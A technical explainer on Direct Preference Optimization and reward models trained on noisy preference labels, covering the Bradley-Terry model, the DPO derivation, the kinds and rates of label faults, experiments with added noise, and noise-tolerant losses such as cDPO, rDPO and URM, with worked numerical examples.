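# Robust reward models for Direct Preference Optimization with noisy preference data

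## From preference labels to a DPO policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of open language models still use it in 2026.

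DPO trains on preference labels as if they were all correct, but many are faulty. Some are flipped, meaning they are the opposite of the true preference, perhaps because an annotator misread an answer. Others reflect an artifact, a feature such as length or bold type that influences the label without making the answer serve the prompt better. One remedy is to train a separate reward model that is robust to these faults and use it to choose or relabel the pairs for DPO. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for artifacts and reported large gains on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. Whether such gains mean better alignment depends partly on how the labels are processed and used in training.

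### The label and the reward model

Before DPO, a developer trains a model on a large body of text and then fine-tunes it on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the fine-tuned model then produces two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one.

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The first answer, one line long, recommends ten to twelve minutes and then cold water. The second is four paragraphs long, with bold headings, and recommends six minutes, which leaves the yolk soft. An annotator marks the short answer as chosen.

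To learn from that mark, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

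Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the short answer has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1, people prefer the short one with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%.

A label against the better answer is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In this example, 27 in 100 annotators would pick the long answer, and under the model, their choice would be ordinary variation. Work on noisy labels often ignores this variation. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the true probability of preferring the better answer to 1, so every label for the other answer counts as noise.

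Nobody observes the true rewards, so a developer estimates them. A reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets, called the margin, is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a margin of −1 gives a loss of 1.31, so training increases the margin. The loss and the predicted preference depend only on the margin, a property DPO relies on. For example, adding 5 to the reward of both egg answers would change neither.

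A reward model of this kind is pointwise, meaning it takes one answer and returns one score. A pairwise reward model takes the prompt and both answers together and returns the probability that the first is better. Liu and colleagues use a pairwise model that outputs a letter, and the probability it assigns to "A" is the estimated preference for answer A. During training, they randomly swap the order of the answers, along with the label, to remove any bias towards the first or second position.

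The pairwise model can represent every preference that the Bradley-Terry model can, and others besides. For example, it can represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of single scores could reproduce. Liu and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had found it more accurate. However, ranking eight answers takes 28 evaluations with a pairwise model if each answer is compared with every other, and only eight with a pointwise model.

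### From reward to policy

In RLHF the reward model is a means to an end. The developer uses it to train the policy, meaning the language model that is learning to answer, written $\pi_\theta$. The aim is a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

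The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers cannot differentiate this objective directly because text consists of discrete tokens, so they turned to reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). This requires sampling answers from the policy throughout training, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

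DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. For a given prompt, one can rewrite the objective as

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_r\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is $\pi_r$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that high-reward answers gain probability only relative to what the reference model gave them.

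The obstacle is $Z(x)$, the partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by turning the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimal one, and taking the negative logarithm as before, yields the DPO loss:

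$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss with an implicit reward, $\hat r(y)$, in place of the explicit one. The implicit reward is the score that DPO assigns to an answer, based on how much more or less probable the answer has become since training began. The margin keeps its meaning but now uses implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that expresses the same preferences.

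### One loss in numbers

Suppose training on the egg pair is under way with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives for a small chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the long answer starts with a much lower total than the short one. The other figures in this example are invented.

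| Answer | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (chosen) | −20 | −18 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Long (rejected) | −180 | −183 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was about 0.69. Training has since increased the margin for this pair, as intended.

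The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on how the chosen answer's log-probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer's log-probability had dropped from −20 to −22 and the rejected answer's from −180 to −187, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss would be the same.

If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the same policy would have a margin of −0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.97. The size of the correction would also change, because the gradient of the loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, multiplied by $\beta$. The correctly labelled pair gets a weight of 0.38 and the flipped one 0.62. This disparity grows as the policy improves. At margins of 3 and −3, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the flipped pair gets about twenty times as much weight. Wang and colleagues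 consider this a weakness because mislabelled pairs often end up with large negative margins. But Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without the weighting.

### Why train a reward model at all?

Much of DPO's appeal was that it needed no reward model, and in the first experiments leaving it out did not visibly hurt performance. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. The experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy would generalise to unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

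A reward model is useful for DPO mainly because DPO needs labeled pairs of answers. Ideally, the answers come from the model being trained, since those are the answers whose probabilities need correcting. However, new human labels for each model are expensive, and developers prefer to reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. Where the original fine-tuned model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues reduced this mismatch by first fine-tuning a reference model on the chosen answers. Alternatively, a reward model trained on human labels can label as many new answers as the developer samples, including on-policy pairs, which consist of answers from the model being trained.

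There are thus two ways of using DPO, and Liu and colleagues mention both:

- **A fixed labelled dataset.** The pairs go into the loss as the annotators left them. The only reward anywhere in the process is the implicit one.
- **Pairs that pass through an explicit reward model.** The reward model may relabel existing pairs, filter out doubtful ones, or select a chosen and a rejected answer from several new samples. DPO then trains on the result.

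The loss is identical in both cases, but $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from different sources. A more robust reward model can improve a DPO policy only in the second case.

Relabelling pairs with an ordinary reward model can help correct flipped labels, even though the model learned from the same kind of labels that DPO could have used directly. If one annotator misjudged the eggs, a reward model trained on thousands of other comparisons may still score the correct answer higher, and relabelling then repairs the pair. This works because random mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel out. An artifact does not cancel, because it pushes many labels the same way. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the chosen answers are the longer ones, so a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Such a model would spread the preference for length to every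 new pair it labelled.

Some developers instead keep the reward model and drop DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model because the reward then acts on the policy's own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. On-policy pairs only partly meet this objection, since the policy keeps changing during training after the pairs are sampled. One can also use a reward model without training a policy on its scores, by sampling *n* answers and returning the one with the highest score (best-of-*n*). In dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO similar to or better than best-of-128, which requires 128 answers to every question.

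In recent technical reports, the word "preference" fits the data only loosely. In *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took many of the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the matching rejected answers from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. For the version without visible reasoning, they added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, using 259,922 prompts in all. They paired a stronger model with a weaker one following *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that a clear gap in quality between the two answers can matter more than the quality of the chosen one.

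Elsewhere the label comes from a score or a ranking. For writing tasks, Li and colleagues sampled answers from their models, scored them with a reward model trained in-house, and used the scores to form pairs. They built the instruction-following pairs by hand. *Thomson* (2026) describes pairs labelled by an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human annotator. The judge compares candidate answers two at a time, and the answer with the most wins becomes the chosen one. To avoid bias towards related models, no candidate comes from the judge's model family.

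Both kinds of label error can remain even without human annotators. In the Olmo 3 pairs built from two model sizes, the large model's answer is labeled as chosen, so the label is flipped whenever the small model answered better. The large model also tended to write longer answers. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of these pairs. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

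## What is wrong with preference labels, and how often

A preference label can be faulty in four ways. It may be a random flip, an error that depends on the particular pair, the result of a bias towards some artifact, or a forced choice between equally good answers. More data helps against only some of these faults.

A random flip, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button, is unrelated to the content of the pair. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for such mistakes in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. In one conversation about dating, the user likes the idea of board games and asks for "any others". The chosen answer sticks to board games but names none, while the rejected answer suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues count this as a clear mislabel,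 although the user might have meant other board games.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the prompt and the answers. For example, one prompt in a dataset studied in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asks for a number theory algorithm, and one answer gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and does not solve the problem. An annotator who does not know the mathematics could easily miss this error, but would be unlikely to misjudge answers to a question about necklaces.

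A bias towards artifacts skews many labels in the same direction. Annotators in a hurry may take the four paragraphs and bold headings of the long egg answer as signs of care. Similarly, LLM judges often favour long answers with factual errors, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

In a forced choice, neither answer is better but the annotator has to pick one. HH-RLHF offered no "both are bad" option, and Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both answers gave usable advice on harmful acts such as cheating on an exam. The annotator then picks at random or goes by a trivial detail. The resulting label is arbitrary rather than flipped, because there is no true preference to reverse.

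### Disagreement that is not error

Two annotators can read the same pair carefully and still disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides the true label, such as variation caused by inattention or unclear instructions. When a task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience, the paper treats their disagreement as signal that developers should record and analyse.

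Zhang and colleagues examined how much disagreement is of this second sort. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The standard release of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with high disagreement.

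The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in an answer were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Other disputes came from vague prompts. For example, one user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer was an in-character introduction and the other was a command prompt, both reasonable readings of the request.

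A preference for the longer answer can be an artifact, or it can be real, as when a user wants a full explanation, and a single label cannot show which it is.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement, but developers often discard it by taking a majority vote, which treats a 60% preference as unanimous. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or every individual label. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels predicted, on average, a 66% chance that the answer it scored higher would be preferred. Training on every individual label reduced this to 58%. On disputed pairs, however, both models predicted preferences about as strong as on pairs where annotators agreed.

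*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may have no stable preference for a label to record. If so, some disagreement is neither a mistake nor a difference in values. The paper argues that developers should check for stable preferences before they fit reward models to individual annotators.

### How many labels are faulty?

Pan and colleagues published estimates of the noise rate in five datasets in 2026. They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look improbable. The estimated noise rate is the share of samples flagged.

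| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These are not flip rates for preference pairs. For the first three datasets, Pan and colleagues used scores for single answers: severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness in HelpSteer and overall quality in UltraFeedback. They labelled an answer positive if its score was above the median and negative otherwise. HH-RLHF has no such scores. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the 161,000 training pairs usually reported for Anthropic's data, which suggests that each answer was counted separately, as chosen or rejected. If so, many flags would be meaningless, since an answer may be chosen only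 because the alternative was worse, and a classifier given one answer at a time has no information about the alternative.

A flag means that a label and a classifier disagree, and either may be wrong. The classifier may be weak, the pair may be a close call, or the annotator may have an unusual but honest preference. The 47.77% estimate for SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit comments, cannot be a rate of random flips. At that rate, any model would disagree with at least about 48% of the labels, but a reward model from 2023 disagreed with only 26.3%, according to a table in Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*.

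A low estimate also doesn't show that the labels are good. If annotators consistently reward length, the classifier learns the same bias, and the biased labels look normal. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues treat the original labels of the three low-noise datasets as correct and add artificial flips to them.

Papers on noisy preferences more often quote a range of 20% to 40%. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite Gao and colleagues, who gave it in their abstract. The range summarises a table of disagreement rates from earlier papers. Only one entry, 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench questions, concerns human annotators. The others record how often language models or reward models disagreed with a reference label, and range from 15% to about 41%.

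Disagreement equals the flip rate only if the reference is always right. Suppose two annotators have the same flip rate $\eta$, make mistakes independently, and judge only pairs that have a correct answer. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Disagreement of 20% to 40% then implies a flip rate of only about 11% to 28%. If some of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference, the flip rate is lower still. The often-repeated range is therefore better read as a measure of how much annotators differ than of how often they make mistakes.

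### What uniform flips do to an ideal reward model

Suppose now that every label has the same flip rate $\eta$, and let $p$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator prefers A and the label is correct, with probability $(1-\eta)p$, or the annotator prefers B and the label is flipped, with probability $\eta(1-p)$. The share of labels for A is therefore

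$$q = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An ideal reward model, which has unlimited data and can fit any probability, predicts exactly $q$. If it predicts $s$, its average loss is $-q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$, which is lowest at $s = q$. Wang and colleagues derive the same result for DPO, with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one.

The second form of the equation shows that flips move every probability towards one half. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a probability above one half stays above it, so the better answer keeps the higher reward. With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the fitted probability is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The next table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger preference.

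| True probability | Fitted probability at η = 0.2 | True margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Label noise shrinks the fitted margin most when the preference is strong. With 20% of labels flipped, the margin cannot exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however clear the difference between the answers. A policy trained with DPO therefore shifts less toward the better answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true preference probability of $p = 0.9$, the log-probability of the better answer should rise by 22 relative to the other, but under noise it rises by only 10.5.

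A pointwise reward model cannot reproduce even these weakened margins exactly. Suppose A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, so that A beats C by 4.39. If labels are flipped at a rate of 0.2, the margins become 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, so its third margin must equal the sum of the first two, which is 2.09. A pairwise model doesn't have this constraint and can fit all three.

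### Why real training fares worse

The ideal model needs unlimited data, but most datasets have one label per pair. Label flips at rate $\eta$ multiply the signal by $1-2\eta$ and leave the random scatter about as large. To compensate, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Overfitting makes this worse. The fitted margin of 1.05 is an average over many labels, but a large network can memorise each label separately. The margin for a flipped pair then becomes strongly negative, and the standard loss adds to the problem by giving such pairs the most weight. Forced choices cause similar harm. With $p = 0.5$, the ideal model predicts 0.5 at any flip rate, but a network trained on a single arbitrary label can learn a preference that nobody holds.

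Unlimited data would not help with uneven noise. Suppose annotators get 60% of labels wrong on the hardest tenth of the pairs and 16% wrong on the rest. The average flip rate is only about 20%, but on a hard pair with $p = 0.9$ the share of labels for the better answer is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$, so even an ideal model would rank the worse answer higher. Pan and colleagues make the same point by splitting the expected loss on each input into the loss against the true label, weighted by the chance that the label is right, and the loss against wrong labels, weighted by the chance of error. Training therefore mostly fits the wrong labels on inputs where errors are likely.

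A bias towards artifacts can also reverse preferences. If the short egg answer deserves a reward higher by 1, but annotators effectively add 1.5 to the longer answer for its length, the labels imply that the short answer's reward is lower by 0.5. More labels of the same kind make that estimate more precise but don't remove the bias, and methods that tolerate random flips aren't designed to correct it.

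### Experiments with added noise

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise on DPO, using models that were small for the time. They trained a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. A fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model, then corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50%.

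The experiments added noise to the preference labels in three ways. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model, so pairs with close scores were the most likely to be mislabeled. Gaussian noise added random errors to the gold scores before comparing them, to imitate an inaccurate reward model. After DPO training, the win rate was the share of new prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's answer above the starting model's. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and helpful dialogue.

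Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points, so the 30-point drop described in the abstract applies only at high noise rates. At 45% noise, the policy still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where labels carry no information, it did slightly worse than the starting model. The three types of noise were similarly harmful at equal rates.

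Stronger regularisation did not help, whether through a larger $\beta$ or through dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in gold score improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it removed over half the data. It did not help against random noise, which flipped clear pairs as often as close ones. In practice, developers would not have the gold scores, and [a later step in the pipeline, the search for individual flips, is limited because a single label is weak evidence].

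None of the three types of noise favours long answers or any other artifact, so the finding that the type of noise hardly matters applies to errors scattered around the gold scores, not to bias. Any bias the gold model had learned from its own training labels would also have counted as truth, both in the labels and in the final win rate.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theory that fits this pattern of slow and then rapid decline. It covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply a different loss to the same margin. Im and Li ask how often a trained model ranks a new pair wrongly after a limited number of training steps. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, with opposite preferences in each. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays near zero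 as long as the flip rate satisfies

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, $N$ the number of pairs and $\gamma$ a measure of how tight the clusters are. With more pairs or tighter clusters, training tolerates a flip rate closer to one half. For loose clusters, the number of pairs required grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors, which contains the same penalty as the simple argument about weakened signals. Near a flip rate of one half, the error rises roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

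To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, flipping up to half of the labels. As more labels were flipped, accuracy held up longer on the set whose two clusters were further apart, under all three losses. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters better and was also more robust, while a smaller model did worse on both. These tasks are much simpler than choosing between two long chat answers, and the theory assumes single-token responses. Im and Li also expect their result to hold for uneven noise, using the average flip rate. That is plausible when the noise varies independently of content, but not when most labels for a recognisable kind of prompt are wrong.

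Annotators can also avoid forced choices by reporting how much better one answer is than the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 labels with seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" through 0 for a tie to +3 for "significantly better". Minimizing their loss fits the thresholds between levels together with the rewards. They then corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs for testing reward models.

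Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when labels were shifted up or down by one level, even when every label was shifted. But a one-level shift never reverses a preference; at most it turns a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. The result therefore shows robustness to annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference, but not to reversed preferences.

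Replacing labels with random levels is closer to flipping them, but only three of the seven levels contradict a given preference, so replacing 50% of the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences. Accuracy fell to 75.7% with 50% replaced. With 25% replaced it was 80.4%, which Afsharrad and colleagues describe as matching the clean result, though it is almost four points lower. That drop is hard to interpret because accuracy under one-level shifts also varied by about four points, with no clear trend. They did not train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same corrupted labels, so the experiment cannot show whether graded labels make a reward model more robust than binary ones.

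## Losses that tolerate flipped labels

A developer who suspects flipped labels can change the loss without changing the pairs. The same change works for reward models and for DPO because both losses depend only on the margin Δ. The alternative losses differ in the weight they give each pair, which is how strongly a training step pushes that pair's margin up. This weight is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ.

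The standard loss, $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$, weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the pairs whose labels disagree most with the model get the most weight. This makes sense if labels always match what annotators preferred. At a margin of −4, the model gives the observed label a probability of only 1.8%, and only a higher margin can raise that probability.

With a flip rate of 20%, a margin of −4 can also result from a flipped label. If the margin is right, Bayes' rule gives a 93% probability that the label is flipped. The standard loss doesn't account for this possibility and gives the pair a weight of 0.98, about eight times the weight of a pair with a margin of +2.

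### Two corrections with opposite signs

The oldest remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the certain label with a probability of $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed flip rate. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, applied it to DPO in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO (cDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a debiased loss, rDPO, with the same two terms but a minus sign between them:

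$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \epsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose this form so that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For example, a pair with a margin of 2 when correctly labelled has a clean loss of 0.13. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its rDPO loss is −0.54 if the label is correct and 2.79 if it is flipped. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.13 again. The result depends on every label having the same flip rate and on the developer knowing that rate. They suggest tuning it by cross-validation.

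The relation between the two losses is easier to see after substituting $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, which holds for any margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\Delta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,\Delta$$

Label smoothing therefore penalises large margins, and debiasing favours them. The weights are $\sigma(-\Delta) - \epsilon$ for cDPO and $\sigma(-\Delta) + \epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ for rDPO.

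With unlimited data, only the second correction, the debiased loss, moves the fitted preference toward the true one. As the previous section showed, flips at a rate of 0.2 turn a true preference of 0.9 into a label share of 0.74, which the standard loss fits. The debiased loss fits 0.9, while label smoothing fits 0.64, weakening the preference further. Smoothing can therefore be justified only by its effect when data is limited. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, its weight turns negative above a margin of 1.39, so a network that memorises its labels stops increasing the margin there, for correct and flipped pairs alike.

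The debiased loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no such stopping point. A network that can memorise individual labels will keep raising the margins of flipped pairs too. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO updates push harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but argue that correct pairs outweigh them on average. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. This matches the increase that the previous section derived from the weakened signal.

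Their main experiment used film reviews. A GPT-2 model completed the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive text. They removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and flipped the labels on 40% of the rest. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

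Smoothing did better when used to train the reward model. Policies optimised with PPO, using reward models trained on the flipped pairs, earned an average reward of 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing. The task is easy, though, since a single property decides which answer is better.

### Modelling the flip

One can also put the flip into the probability model itself. If every label has a flip rate of $\eta$, the probability of the observed label is

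$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,\sigma(-\Delta) = (1-\eta)\,\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad \text{where} \quad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The negative logarithm of this expression is the exact likelihood loss for a known flip rate. It has two parts:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1} \;-\; \log(1-\eta)$$

The second part is a constant, so it does not affect training. The first part is the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026. With implicit rewards in the margin, it becomes their Unbiased Direct Preference Optimization (UDPO) loss. They derived the loss differently, by working out how flips distort an ideal model's margin, substituting the distorted margin into the standard loss and dropping the constant $\log(1+a)$, which equals $-\log(1-\eta)$.

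Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same likelihood in 2024 but did not adopt it because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. That difference matters less than where the loss has its minimum, and with the correct flip rate the exact likelihood loss has its minimum at the true probability. In the example above, it recovers 0.9 from a label share of 0.74, as rDPO does. Both losses also recover margins that add up across answers, so a pointwise reward model can fit them, unlike the distorted margins that flips produce.

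The two losses differ in how they treat individual pairs. The URM weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + a} - \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + 1}$$

The first fraction is the probability that the label is correct, given the margin and the flip rate. The second is $\sigma(\Delta)$, the model's prediction before accounting for the label. At a margin of −4 and a flip rate of 0.2, the first is 0.07 and the second is 0.02, so the weight is their difference, 0.05. The next table gives the weights for all four losses at this flip rate. A negative weight means that training reduces the margin.

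| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Debiased (rDPO) | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| URM and UDPO | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Label smoothing does little to stop flipped pairs from dominating late in training. A pair whose label the model strongly contradicts still gets a gradient weight of 0.78, while correctly labeled pairs that the model is confident about lose some of their margin.

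Debiasing adds 1/3 to every weight, so the contradicted pair at −4 has about three times the weight of the correct pair at +2, compared with eight times under the standard loss. This ratio probably matters more than the absolute values, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel any constant scaling of the loss.

The URM weight is highest at a margin of about −0.7 and falls on either side. Once a flipped pair has a strongly negative margin, it has little effect on training. The same is true of a correctly labelled pair that the model gets badly wrong, because both pairs get the same weight at the same margin. URM therefore relies on the model learning the right preference from other pairs before it memorises the flipped label. At the start of DPO training every margin is zero, so every pair, flipped or not, has a weight of 0.30.

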